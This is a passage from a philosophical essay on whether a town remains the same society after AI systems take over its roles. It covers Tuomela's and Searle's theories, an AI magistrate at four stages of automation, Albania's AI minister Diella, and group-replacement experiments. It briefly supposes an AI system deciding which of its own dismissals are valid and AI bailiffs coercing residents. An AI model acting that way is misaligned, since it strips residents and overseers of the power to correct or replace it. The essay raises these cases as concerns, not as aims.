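After the handover the town easily meets the condition about causal descent, since the residents are the same people. Whether it meets the condition about ethos depends on what the ethos was. If the ethos consisted of the town's dialect, feast days and care for the old, it may be unchanged. If the residents had prided themselves on baking their own bread and judging their own quarrels, the handover changed the ethos, and the answer depends on whether they accepted the change together. A town that voted on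 each post would meet the condition. It is less clear that a town would if each office bought an AI system to save money and nobody considered how many posts had been handed over in all.

Tuomela's conditions about acceptance and belief include nothing about work. A thousand people could spend their days apart and still accept, and know that they all accept, that they are the same town with a somewhat different way of life. Read literally, his conditions allow people who do nothing together to remain a group.

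But for Tuomela, being committed to an ethos means being committed to acting on it. A volunteer lifeboat crew is still a crew in a year without wrecks, because its members stand ready to launch. If machines will perform every future rescue, the members can be as loyal as before, but it is unclear what they stand ready to do. The residents are in that position only if their ethos consisted of the work that AI systems now perform. Raising children, keeping feast days and visiting the sick give people plenty to do together without jobs, though a town whose common life was mostly work would have far less left to be committed to.

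In Tuomela's theory of hierarchical groups, authorized leaders can form an intention on behalf of everyone, and he assumes that the inactive members accept it. Before the handover, the mayor could do this for the 600 residents without posts. Afterwards, all 1,000 residents are inactive members, unless some keep offices with real authority. Either the residents must accept the group's intentions directly, perhaps in a meeting, or an AI system must have the authority to accept them on the residents' behalf.

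The bond version also has trouble with some of the people it most needs to include. A newborn has made no joint commitment and accepts no ethos, and the same may be true of a resident with severe dementia. A theorist can plausibly say that they belong because the committed members treat them as belonging, but this makes their place in the society depend on what others think of them. The plural view avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the residents exist.

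De Haan found another gap in Tuomela's conditions, which is that two later groups can meet them at once. Suppose that 300 residents refuse the handover, cross the river and set up a town with a human magistrate and human bakers, while 700 stay with the AI systems. Both groups descend from the old town, and each might accept that it continues the old town. But they are two towns, so they cannot both be identical with the old one.

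He proposed adding a condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a later group is the original only if no other candidate continues it more closely. Nozick's example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Nozick supposed that three of them went on meeting in Istanbul, believing the rest dead, while nine met in the United States. He judged that the American group was the Circle and the Istanbul group an offshoot, but that the Istanbul group would have been the Circle if the American one had not existed.

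De Haan gives more weight to ethos than to numbers. He says that if most of a campaign group changes its cause and a sizeable minority does not, the minority is the old group. The 300 people across the river could therefore be the town, if running their own affairs defined it. The 700 who stayed would then have founded a new town.

### Whether identity is what matters

Much of this trouble comes from asking which later group is numerically the same as the earlier one. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Responding to historical injustices*, argues that a group can survive without an answer to that question. He adapts an argument Derek Parfit made about persons.

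In one thought experiment, a chief dies and leaves twin heirs, and her people divide into two groups. Both keep the old memories, institutions and traditions, and both believe they are the original group. If a disaster had destroyed one half, the original group would have survived as the other. It would be strange if the group failed to survive only because both halves did. The halves are also alike in every relevant way, so there is no reason to say that the group survives as one rather than the other. Truccone-Borgogno concludes that it survives as both. But the two halves are not identical to each other, as they would have to be if each were identical to the original group. So survival does not require numerical identity.

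Nozick's condition conflicts with an early step in this argument, Truccone-Borgogno's assumption that whether one half continues the group cannot depend on what happens to the other half. Nozick thought it could, as his example of the Istanbul philosophers illustrates. Those who share his intuition will say that the original group ended when it divided equally. But even they may grant the practical point, because it would be odd for both halves to lose all their claims just because neither continued the group more closely than the other.

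Truccone-Borgogno writes about claims to redress for past wrongs. A court in New Zealand had to decide who should recover the fishing rights that colonizers had taken from Māori tribes. Many Māori had since moved to the cities and formed urban authorities that did much of what the tribes had done. The court awarded the rights to the tribes alone, because the urban authorities had not existed when the rights were taken. Truccone-Borgogno thinks the court applied the wrong test, since both the tribes and the urban authorities might stand in the right relation to the people who were wronged.

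He describes that relation as a series of overlapping chains of shared customs, practices, institutions and stories, so the latest members need not share any custom with the earliest. For groups that merge, he adds that the members should value what they are merging into, and he gives weight to whether they controlled the direction and speed of the change. His main example is the Mapuche and Tehuelche peoples of Argentina. On one account of their history, they gradually became one people as each adopted practices of the other that it valued. If one had suddenly imposed its practices on the other, he says, it would be much harder to argue that the other had survived.

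Applied to the handover, his argument would make survival a matter of degree, depending on how much of the old customs, institutions and memory continues and whether the residents controlled the change. A handover that residents chose post by post over fifty years would do well on both counts, while one that a supplier completed in a weekend without asking them would do badly, even if every resident and every post survived.

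Debts were one reason to care about numerical identity, but Truccone-Borgogno holds that claims can pass to a group's continuation even without it. For those who owe, his argument rests on inheritance. Many Argentines say they descend from later immigrants and so have no responsibility for the nineteenth-century campaigns in which the state killed indigenous people and took their land. He answers that they cannot consistently claim the country's constitution and public schools as an inheritance from earlier members while disowning the wrongs that came from the same people. By the same reasoning, residents who live on what the town's AI systems produce, and who call the waterworks theirs, could not disown the old town's pollution of its neighbours downstream.

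The argument applies less well to case (d), because Truccone-Borgogno wrote about divisions and mergers among living people and describes chains that people maintain together. AI systems might preserve every institution in the town, but no one would be left to inherit the town's claims unless the systems were members.

### Where each view finds the surviving society

The table applies three positions to the town. On the simple roles view, a society's survival depends only on whether its structure of filled roles continues, and anything that can do the work can fill a role. On the simple people view, it depends only on whether the members or their successors continue. The bond version adds that they must still share a commitment or an ethos. The verdicts in the table are inferences from these definitions.

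| Case | Simple roles view | Simple people view | Bond version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Children take over | Continues in the 400 filled posts | Continues in the children, as successors | Continues if the children take up the ethos |
| (b) Handover | Continues in the AI-run institutions | Continues in the 1,000 residents | Continues if the residents stay committed to a shared ethos |
| (c) Posts abolished | Ends | Continues in the residents | Continues if the bond did not depend on the posts |
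| (d) Residents die out | Continues in the AI-run institutions | Ends | Ends, unless AI systems are members and share the ethos |

The simple views give opposite answers in cases (c) and (d). Case (c) has real parallels, such as the Crow, a Native American people who outlived their way of life. Both simple views imply that the society survives the handover, but the roles view locates it in the courts, laboratories and ministries, which are still running, while the people view locates it in the residents, so it would survive even if the courts stopped. Of the three views, only the bond version implies that the handover could end the society while all its people and posts remained.

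Two theorists who agree that a civilization survives can still disagree about who belongs to it. If a society's members are whoever fills its roles, as on Ritchie's account, AI systems that hold the posts are members and the residents are only beneficiaries. If a society is its people, the residents are members and the AI systems are equipment, unless the residents admit them. The difference matters because a member normally has some standing to say what the clinic's rules should be, whereas a beneficiary can only ask the clinic to follow them.

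The disagreement also affects what the institutions owe, and to whom. Suppose the clinic's AI administrator can spend its budget on either the pensioners' hip operations or more reliable computers for the court. On the people view, the clinic belongs to the residents, and neglecting them harms the society itself. On the simple roles view, the pensioners have only the claims that the clinic's role gives them. If someone revises that role to put the computers first, the pensioners lose something, but the society may still be thriving.

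De Haan argues that a group can have duties of its own only if it can revise its intentions and no one else can block or dictate the revision at will. Organized groups with an accepted way of making decisions may qualify, but a riot mob or three friends on a walk cannot, although each person in them still has duties. He illustrates the condition with John, a man whose brain contains a device that lets a neuroscientist prevent any change in his intentions. Whether John does the right thing is not up to him, even when the neuroscientist allows it.

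Residents who keep an assembly that can overrule the AI systems could still owe a debt together. If they let the assembly lapse, the 1,000 residents would have no way to decide anything as a town. If the AI administration could veto every resolution, the assembly would be in John's position, even if no veto ever came. A creditor would then face residents who could not take on an obligation as a group, and institutions that could make decisions but had no residents taking part in them. Under the roles view, the creditor would bill the institutions, while under the people view it would bill the residents, who might have no collective way to respond.

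The two views could also agree at the handover and disagree later. Suppose the residents have fewer children each decade, while AI systems keep every post filled. Once the population has fallen from 1,000 to 200, a roles theorist can say that the society is as strong as ever, while a people theorist will say that four-fifths of it has gone.

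## Whether an AI system can hold a social role

On most versions of the roles view, a society survives the handover to AI if humans keep their roles in name or if AI systems can fill those roles themselves. Ritchie and Pagano set general conditions for filling a role, such as sharing intentions or having reasons. Individual roles can also have their own conditions.

Lasagni illustrates this with the band Florence and The Machine. Its musicians have changed over the years, and fans still regarded it as the same band after the drummer left in 2018. They probably would not if the singer, Florence Welch, left. Lasagni argues that this doesn't count against the roles view, because the band's structure includes a position that only Welch can fill. The Beatles may have had four such positions.

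A structure can also restrict a position to certain kinds of occupant. Lasagni adds in a note that only individuals or groups occupy positions in an organized group, which leaves open whether an AI system counts as an individual.

These restrictions come from what she calls the structure's grounds, the social facts that make it the structure it is, such as charters, contracts, agreements and habits. The grounds also limit how much the structure can change while the group stays the same. A prize committee that switches from majority voting to unanimity is still the same committee if its charter allows both, but it is a different group if the charter forbids unanimity and gives the members no power to amend it. Italy cut its parliament from 945 members to 600 by a procedure compatible with its constitution, so Lasagni counts the smaller parliament as the same one.

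For the town, the answer would depend on its charter. A charter that reserves the magistracy for adult residents excludes an AI system unless the residents amend it. One that requires only "a fit and impartial judge" might allow it. Most charters do not specify that a judge must be human, because the people who wrote them had no reason to. The omission could mean that the town doesn't mind an AI judge, or that everyone assumed the judge would be human. Lasagni accepts that some grounds are unwritten beliefs and habits, and she treats how to identify them as an unsolved problem.

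Her test also has an odd result. She says the committee that defied its charter would probably incur sanctions, but if it is a new group, the sanctions fall on a group that did not exist before the offence. It seems more natural to say that the old committee broke its rules. Likewise, a town that illegally appointed an AI magistrate might still have its old court, with an unlawful magistrate.

### Doing the work and holding the post

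A minister who signs a letter written by a civil servant holds a role without doing all its tasks. An impostor might do a magistrate's work for a month and give excellent rulings, but those rulings would bind nobody because the impostor does not hold the role.

The American philosopher John Searle explained what the impostor lacks in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A screwdriver works because of its shape, but a banknote works only because people accept it as money. Searle called the banknote's function a status function, meaning one that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively recognize it as having a certain status. His formula for this was "X counts as Y in context C". One of his examples is a wall that crumbles until only a line of stones is left. The stones could not keep anyone out, but they still mark the boundary as long as the people on both sides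 treat them as a boundary.

A magistrate's status consists of rights and duties, which Searle called deontic powers. In Uzquiano's example, the same nine justices make up the Supreme Court and an ethics committee, but they can interpret the constitution only as the court, because people recognize that power only in the court. Recognition does not require approval. A man who loathes the magistrate still recognizes her status if he pays the fine because he accepts that she can impose it.

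This seems to make it easy for an AI system to become a magistrate, since its output is a judgment if the residents treat it as one. The stones are a boundary even though they have no understanding, so perhaps an AI system doesn't need any either.

A magistrate has the power to bind people, and also has duties to hear both sides, give reasons and stand aside when her brother is a party to the case. An object can bind people without having any duties. When a tied election is settled by drawing lots, as happens in some places, the slip of paper binds the losing candidate, but nobody thinks the slip is the returning officer or blames it if someone has rigged the draw. A town's residents can give an AI system's rulings binding force by accepting them. But if the system cannot bear a magistrate's duties, someone else has to, and the town has divided one role between two occupants.

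### Duties, blame and dismissal

According to Searle, a duty gives a person a reason to act that does not depend on what she wants. A magistrate who would like to go home, for example, stays to hear the last witness because it is her duty. An AI system can also hear every witness, but there is disagreement over whether it does so for a reason or only behaves as if it did.

Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never amount to understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for matching Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. The man understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. They can point out that an AI magistrate may drop a line of argument when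 a lawyer shows that it rests on a repealed statute, and that we would cite the same behaviour as evidence that a human magistrate responds to reasons. Philosophers still disagree about whether such behaviour is enough for understanding.

The law gives companies duties, although a company has no mind apart from the minds of its people. Searle held that a corporation's powers and duties ultimately belong to actual people, such as its directors and shareholders. If he was right, companies are a precedent for an AI magistrate only when humans are responsible for it.

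Blame serves several purposes, and an AI system can meet some of them. If a court run by an AI system wrongly fines a baker, he wants his money back, which an insurance fund can provide. He also wants the court to stop making that mistake, and engineers may be able to correct the system more reliably than a reprimand would correct a human magistrate. But he may also want to condemn whoever wronged him, and that seems to require someone who could have done better and who minds having done wrong.

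An AI magistrate whose supplier can rewrite its dispositions at any time is in much the same position as de Haan's John, the man with the neuroscientist's device in his brain. A town would be rash to appoint a system that nobody could correct, but on de Haan's reasoning the power to correct it may stop it from having duties of its own. A town does not face this choice with human magistrates, because it has no way to rewrite their dispositions and can dismiss them instead.

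A town can dismiss an AI magistrate by switching it off, but it is less clear what the town has appointed or dismissed. If the supplier installs a new model overnight, the town may have a new magistrate whom nobody chose. If forty towns use the same model, they might share one judge or have forty judges who think alike, and an appeal from one copy to another may be of little use. A town could reduce the problem by appointing a particular version for a fixed term and requiring a new appointment after every update.

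### One court in four stages

Suppose a roofer in the town sues a customer who refused to pay for a leaking roof. The court hearing the case could be at any of four stages of automation.

| Stage | Who performs the role | Who holds it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI drafts the opinions | The magistrate decides and the AI system writes | The magistrate | The residents |
| 2. AI decides and the magistrate signs | The AI system, apart from the signature | The magistrate | The residents |
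| 3. The town appoints the AI system | The AI system | The AI system, perhaps with a human who bears its duties | The residents |
| 4. Only AI systems recognize the court | The AI system | The AI system, if recognition by AI systems counts; otherwise nobody | AI systems, if they can benefit; the residents at most indirectly |

In Stage 1, the magistrate hears the roofer, decides that he did the job badly and tells the system to write up her decision. This is close to existing practice, since law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges. She may still miss a flaw in her reasoning, because judges sometimes find such flaws by writing the opinion themselves.

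The roofer can't see the difference between stages 1 and 2, because he receives the same document with the same signature. The stages differ in whether the magistrate would have noticed a bad ruling and refused to sign it. If she has signed 2,000 rulings and changed none, either the system has made no mistakes or she isn't checking. If she isn't checking, she is still answerable, but for signing carelessly rather than for misjudging a roof.

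Stage 3 is a much bigger legal step, but the reasoning may not change, since the same system can produce the same ruling as at stage 2. The difference is whom the roofer can pursue if something went wrong. At stage 2 he can complain about the magistrate, but at stage 3 he needs the town to have decided in advance who is responsible for the system and who pays if somebody has tampered with it.

By stage 4 the residents have stopped using the court and settle their quarrels in the square. AI-run firms still sue one another in the court, accept its rulings and transfer the money. If recognizing a court only means treating its rulings as final, the firms recognize it and its authority continues. If recognition requires understanding, and Searle was right that programs have none, the firms are only exchanging files and there is no court at stage 4. In Luhmann's theory, whether the court still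 exists depends on whether the AI systems understand each other's messages.

Stage 4 could be worse than this. If AI bailiffs enforced the rulings on residents who rejected the court, those residents would obey it because they were forced to, as people obey an invading army.

### For whom a court exists

The court at stage 4 may work perfectly, so anyone who thinks it is no longer the town's court must be relying on whom it serves. Seumas Miller, the Australian philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Social Institutions*, developed an account of this kind in *The Moral Foundations of Social Institutions* (2010). He holds that institutions exist to provide collective goods. A hospital provides health care, a police force provides security and a court provides justice. A collective good in his sense meets three conditions:

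- people produce or maintain it by joint activity, in which each does a part toward an end they share;
- it is available to the whole community;
- it is worth having, and the members of the community have a joint moral right to it.

Up to stage 3, the residents still receive justice and have a right to it. The condition about joint activity is harder to meet. If an AI system has no ends, it can't share one with anybody, and the court's rulings are more like a natural resource than the product of an institution. Miller's account could allow for this if enough human activity remains around the system. The residents might together pay for the court, bring cases to it, choose its rules and review its record, using the AI system as a tool. A court that nobody funded, supervised or thought about would be a weaker case, even if its rulings were fair.

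At stage 4, the court no longer provides the residents with anything, but that alone does not make it a different institution. A court that sells its verdicts is still a court, and people are angry at it because it owes them justice. Miller defines institutions partly by what they ought to provide, so on his account the court can still be the same institution, failing in its duty, as long as the residents still have their claim on it.

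Suppose instead that someone has rewritten its charter to make its purpose settling disputes between AI-run firms. It then owes the residents nothing, and it may be doing its new job very well. On Miller's account, it is better described as a new institution that has taken over the old one's building, files and procedures. A roles theorist who looks only at the structure would disagree, because every position and procedure is the same as before.

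Institutions can survive some changes in whom they serve. The American charity March of Dimes began by fighting polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines made polio rare in the United States. Its leaders chose the change, and the charity still served the same public. Lasagni's margins suggest a similar test for the court. If the residents knowingly gave up the court to the firms, under rules that allowed them to, it might be the same institution with a new purpose. If they discovered only afterward that it had stopped accepting their cases, they could reasonably say they had lost it.

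### Handing over work and taking it back

Simmel used the stock company as his model of a group that can take work back from its organs. The directors run the company, but the shareholders in a general meeting can remove them or set conditions the directors would never have set for themselves. A revolution that deposes a government and returns lawmaking to the people belongs to the same type.

Simmel's most detailed case is the Episcopal Church in the United States, which had no bishop after American independence because the Church of England, the only body that could consecrate one, refused for political reasons. In 1784 the congregations sent clergy and lay delegates, who met and made themselves the church's supreme governing body. Simmel thought this showed that bishops' authority came from the bond among the church's members, although it had seemed to come from above, through consecration.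 If he and Searle are right, an AI magistrate's authority likewise comes from the residents who accept its rulings, and they can withdraw it, although it might seem to come from the magistrate's accuracy.

Simmel also wrote that the members of a very large or complicated group cannot take over its administration themselves. They can only replace the people who make up the administrative organ. Other communities had failed, he wrote, because they could not resume the work when their organs disappeared or became inefficient.

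The practical test for a civilization is whether its people can replace whoever does the work. A town has delegated its justice if it can dismiss its AI magistrate and appoint a lawyer or a competing system. If there is only one supplier and no resident can judge a case, the residents may still have the legal right to dismiss the system but no way to use it, so the right has lost most of its value. It would lose its remaining value if the system also decided which dismissals were valid.

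A town's power to replace the system does not depend on how many tasks the system performs. A town at stage 3 that can still dismiss the system has lost less than a town at stage 2 whose magistrate can no longer tell a good ruling from a bad one.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started that January as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it appears as a woman in traditional dress. Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

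Diella's legal position was weaker than the announcement suggested. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the presidential decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, the kind of restriction on occupants that Lasagni describes. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the law firm Akin, says that ministers must be mentally competent adult citizens and that observers regard the appointment as symbolic. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News. Yet *Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?* (Ceva, 2026) points out that the government's official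 profile presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

On 18 September 2025, screens in Albania's parliament showed the avatar giving a speech while opposition members protested. The speech included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function," which summarizes the simple roles view. According to Fortune (2025), it also included the argument that the constitution refers to duties and accountability, and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". That argument would be fair if the constitution did not address who can be a minister, but according to DW, it does.

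Diella does a good deal of work, but little of it is the work of a minister. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was still technically a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. At the United Nations that September, Rama described it as an AI instrument (*Rama*, Zëri, 2026).

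On 17 November the Diella avatar presented a reform of centralised procurement by video, at Rama's request. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) quoted it as saying that it had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped to issue over 160,000 officially sealed documents. Version 4.0, then 17 days old, lets people ask for a document in ordinary conversation and helps them through the procedure. This is clerical work on a large scale. Diella has a minister's title, but on the public evidence it does not make a minister's decisions. That makes it almost the reverse of the AI system at stage 2 of the court, which decides cases without holding any office.

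After the appointment, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government, saying that she had agreed to lend her face and voice for a year to an assistant on the portal, and that nobody told her the avatar would become a minister. The government rejects her claim. Shehu notes that an assistant answers technical questions, whereas a minister speaks for the state. Bisha says that people now address her in public as "Minister Diella", so the title has won some public recognition, though some people apply it to her instead of the AI.

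The other dispute concerns the agency that built the system. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. As of August 2026, they had charged the director and deputy director, but the courts had indicted nobody, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case weakens the claim that an AI system makes procurement incorruptible, because the people who choose its data, write its instructions and decide which tenders it sees can still be bribed.

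Commentators worried from the start about who would answer for Diella's decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* asked whom a losing bidder could hold to account if Diella awarded contracts, and noted that nobody can impeach an AI. The Lowy Institute quoted an observer's joke that politicians would "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. The decree partly answers this concern by making Rama responsible. Albania has therefore given the title to the system and the duties to a human, much as Searle's account would suggest, and has not yet tested whether an AI system can hold a ministry.

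### Legal personhood and the case for AI role-holders

Holding a social role is different from being a legal person, who can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A child is a legal person but cannot be a magistrate, and a town might treat an AI system as its magistrate while the town remained liable for every mistake the system made.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to scientists and other experts at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons. He quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which says that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who had been harmed facing a faceless entity. He said that decisions about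 life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control.

His description of machines does not settle the legal question, since a company has no experiences either and the law treats it as a person. The warning about responsibility applies to offices as well as to personhood. It is strongest for an AI system that has no money and that its owner could delete on the day a victim sues. It also counts against stage 2, where a magistrate signs rulings on cases she has not judged, so the person harmed would hold the wrong human being responsible.

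AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* says that only animals, usually human ones, can do politics. If this is meant as part of the definition of politics, it excludes AI ministers however well they perform. It would not obviously exclude an AI system from a narrower post, such as deciding whether a fishing licence application is complete.

The best case for recognizing AI role-holders starts with being honest about who decides. If an AI system judges the roofer's case but a human signs the decision, the signature misleads him about who made it, and he may waste his appeal arguing that the magistrate was biased. A formal appointment would identify the system and its version. The town could then attach conditions to the office, such as published reasons, a fixed term, a compensation fund and an appeal to a human. It could also compare the system's record with those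 of earlier magistrates and decline to reappoint it. Many countries already let companies, which are not human beings, act as trustees and executors. And if AI systems turn out to be capable of understanding duties, habit would not be a good enough reason to refuse them every office because of what they are made of.

Much of this argument supports disclosing the AI system's role more than appointing it as magistrate. A town could keep its human magistrate, state on each judgment that an AI system reached it, name the version, and set up the same fund and appeals. Appointing the system adds something only if it can bear some of the duties itself, or if the human who bears them on paper has so little control over the rulings that naming her is misleading. In the second case, the town could instead give her fewer cases and enough time to read them.

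## Experiments on groups whose members or roles change

Philosophers usually test theories of groups on invented cases, such as a court and a committee with the same nine members, and rely on their own intuitions about them. Psychologists have asked ordinary people about similar cases. Their results show how people judge whether a group is the same one, but those judgments may be wrong. Other researchers have set up small groups in laboratories, replaced the members and recorded which habits and feelings lasted.

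### One group or two

*Same people, different group* (Noyes, Keil and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies on whether people think of an organized group as more than its members. One of the four researchers was Ritchie, whose theory of groups as realized structures implies that a group is more than its members.

In the first four studies, participants counted groups with the same members but different structures as different groups, even when both did the same thing. For example, if the same people played chess together on Monday and on Tuesday, participants could count two groups of chess players. In the fourth study, participants treated tables the same way as clubs. They counted tables with the same parts as different when the parts were arranged differently, even though the parts were easy to take apart and put back.

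In the fifth study, participants rated groups as existing in space and time, as concrete objects do. In the sixth, they judged a person exemplary as a member of one group but condemned the same person as a member of another, although both groups had the same members. By that reasoning, a woman could be a model member of the chess club and a terrible member of the film club, even if both clubs had the same twelve members.

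These answers suggest that the plural view, on which a group is simply its members, does not match how people ordinarily count groups. Its defenders can reply, as they do about the court and the committee, that participants were really comparing roles.

The results are less informative about the town, because participants judged whether two structures made two groups, not whether one group survives a change of structure. Two chess clubs with different rules are different clubs, but either could adopt the other's rules and continue to exist. So we can't infer that people would think the town had ended in case (c), where it abolishes its posts. The handover in case (b) keeps the same members and posts but changes who or what performs the roles, which these studies did not vary.

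### The rowboat called Drifter

Another set of experiments did concern change over time, but in objects instead of groups. In the first, 330 people recruited online read a story about an object whose parts had all been replaced. One version was about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago. He has since replaced every plank and kept the old ones in his shed. Last month he assembled the old planks into a second boat, following his original plans. Two friends disagree about which boat is Drifter. Andy thinks it is the one made of the original planks, and Suzy thinks it is the one John has repaired over the years.

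The experimenter varied which boat worked. Some participants read that the repaired boat sailed well and the boat made of old planks sank within minutes. Others read that John's replacements had ruined the repaired boat, while the old planks made a perfect one. A third version of the story did not mention how well either boat sailed. Participants then rated whether they agreed with Suzy or Andy, on a scale where higher ratings meant agreement with Andy.

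| Which boat sails well | Average rating (higher means the original planks are Drifter) |
|---|---|
| The repaired boat | 2.79 |
| The story doesn't say | 3.75 |
| The boat made of the original planks | 5.03 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 1.11 standard deviations, which psychologists call a large effect. Other participants read similar stories about an organism or a rock, and the gaps were 1.04 and 1.28. In a later experiment, people's judgments about whether a rock had survived depended on whether it kept its function, but not detectably on whether the story described it as dented or pulverized. The experimenter also checked whether people were just responding to any detail the story emphasized, but telling them a rock had changed owners had no effect.

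If people think about towns as they think about boats, they may look for the town wherever its work is getting done, which after a handover would be the AI-run court and bakery. But the comparison is flawed because a boat exists to carry people, not to benefit its planks, while a town exists largely for its residents, who correspond to the planks. In case (d), the residents have died out and the bakery has nobody left to serve. Someone who judges by purpose could decide that the town is gone, even though all its work is still being done.

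The experimenter argued that metaphysicians should dismiss these judgments as a guide to the truth about objects, because they depend on an outdated view of nature. He said people unconsciously credit even rocks with purposes. His argument is weaker for courts and schools, which people do create for a purpose.

On Tuomela's account, a group continues partly because its members accept that it does. Belief has no such effect on whether a rock survives a hammer. On this account, the residents' judgment is some evidence about whether their town has continued. The judgment of an online volunteer who has never lived there is much weaker evidence.

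### Replacing the members one at a time

In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell planted an arbitrary norm in small groups to see how long it would outlive the people who started it. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. At first, most members of each group were stooges who publicly exaggerated the movement, and the genuine participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the stooges with new participants, and later replaced those participants too.

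According to the summary by Baum, Richerson and colleagues in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, the exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last stooge had left, so people were following a custom they had learned from others who had themselves learned it. But even though every departing member was replaced, the exaggeration gradually weakened until the groups reported the illusion at its normal strength.

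The sociologist Lynne Zucker used the same illusion in 1977 to test whether a norm lasts longer when its source holds an office. Some participants learned the exaggerated estimate from a person presented as another individual. Zucker told a second group that they were taking part in an organization. She told a third group the same and gave the teacher a title, "light operator". In separate experiments, she measured how uniformly the estimates passed from one generation to the next, how well people maintained them and how strongly they resisted change. All three increased as the setting became more institutional.

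Zucker (1987) later described an institutional pattern of action as one that has the quality of a rule and is embedded in formal structures that aren't tied to particular people. This is close to Simmel's point about kings and thrones. If deference attaches to an office, residents might give an AI magistrate some of the respect they gave her predecessors, which could help the town's customs survive the handover. But the light operator's estimates were wrong, and the title helped to preserve the error. A town that defers to its AI magistrate because of her title could preserve errors in the same way.

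Baum and his colleagues tested what happens when a custom has practical consequences. They put 278 students into groups of four that solved anagrams for money, and every 12 minutes they replaced the longest-serving member with a newcomer. Before each anagram, the group had to agree on red or blue. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out of one, two or three minutes.

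An anagram took about a minute to solve, so red anagrams paid roughly 10 cents a minute. With a one-minute time-out, a blue anagram took two minutes and paid 12.5 cents a minute, which made blue the better choice. With a three-minute time-out, blue paid only about 6 cents a minute. Solving times varied so much that participants found it hard to notice which color paid more, and they had to discuss it and explain it to each newcomer.

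All six groups with a three-minute time-out strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. Groups with a two-minute time-out generally preferred red too, but two of the six later shifted heavily toward blue. Groups with a one-minute time-out preferred blue only weakly, and their preference fluctuated. Each session ran for 10 to 15 generations, so none of the original four members were present for most of it.

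The anagram groups could learn from their earnings as well as from each other, whereas nothing rewarded the exaggerated estimates in the dark room. A handover to AI could leave people able to learn from each other but not from results. Residents might remember why the bakery always kept a day's flour in reserve, but if AI systems manage the flour, residents will no longer experience running out.

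Most of these groups had little division of labour. An exception was a 1983 experiment by Insko and colleagues, in which three four-person "villages" made and traded origami, and one village had more power than the other two. A newcomer replaced one member of each village about every 20 minutes. Production rose over the generations, and the villagers kept talking about strikes, slowdowns and sabotage. The villages were closer to a society than four people looking at a light, but the experimenters had designed their economy. In *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen also found evidence that learning accumulates across several generations of learners, so a group's knowledge can grow even as its members change.

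These experiments resemble case (a), in which the town's children take over, because the participants who gave up their places left. In a handover to AI, the people who were replaced would stay. The experiments do not show what happens to a group's customs when the people who used to practise them are still present but have nothing to do.

### Guests

A temporary stand-in more closely resembles an AI taking over a person's role, because it does a member's work without replacing her as a member. In *Membership Matters*, Arrow and McGrath (1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people over time and sent some of them a temporary member, called a guest. Other groups had unplanned changes, such as absences.

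Arrow and McGrath found that groups with guests or absences did better than stable groups on a task that required them to reflect on how their group worked, but not on other kinds of task. Groups with guests also reported spending more time on their work and less on dealing with conflict. In *The experience and effects of conflict in continuing work groups*, O'Connor, Gruenfeld and McGrath (1993) similarly found that conflict fell when one member left and another joined, but rose after a major change in how the group communicated.

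The effects on how members felt were mixed. Arrow and McGrath found some evidence that groups with changing attendance were more cohesive. But when a guest replaced a regular member, groups with a history of changes felt less positive about themselves than more stable groups did, so the results don't show that people simply get used to replacements.

People also differ in how readily they identify with a group. In *The development of group identity in computer and face-to-face groups*, individual differences explained a substantial part of the variation in group identity, in both original and rearranged groups. After a handover, some residents might therefore still feel they belonged to the town while neighbours in the same position did not.

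An AI system that takes over the mayor's work is somewhat like one of the guests in Arrow and McGrath's study, except that it stays permanently. The guests were also human, they worked alongside regular members, and everyone knew the arrangement was temporary. With only 22 groups, the study could have missed modest effects. Its results are still a reason to measure performance and attachment separately in any study of a handover, since a change of personnel can help one and harm the other.

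### When a machine takes a turn

Two experiments have put machines into chains of human learners. In the earlier one, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues asked 177 people to find paths through small networks. Each path had eight moves, each of which won or lost points. Each player watched the previous player's solution and then entered their own, which the next player watched.

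The researchers built 800 pairs of these chains, each eight players long. One chain in each pair was entirely human, and the other had an algorithm in the second position. People tend to avoid paths that begin with a large loss, even when those paths would bring large rewards later, so the researchers gave the algorithm the opposite bias. They didn't tell participants whether the player they were watching was a human or a machine.

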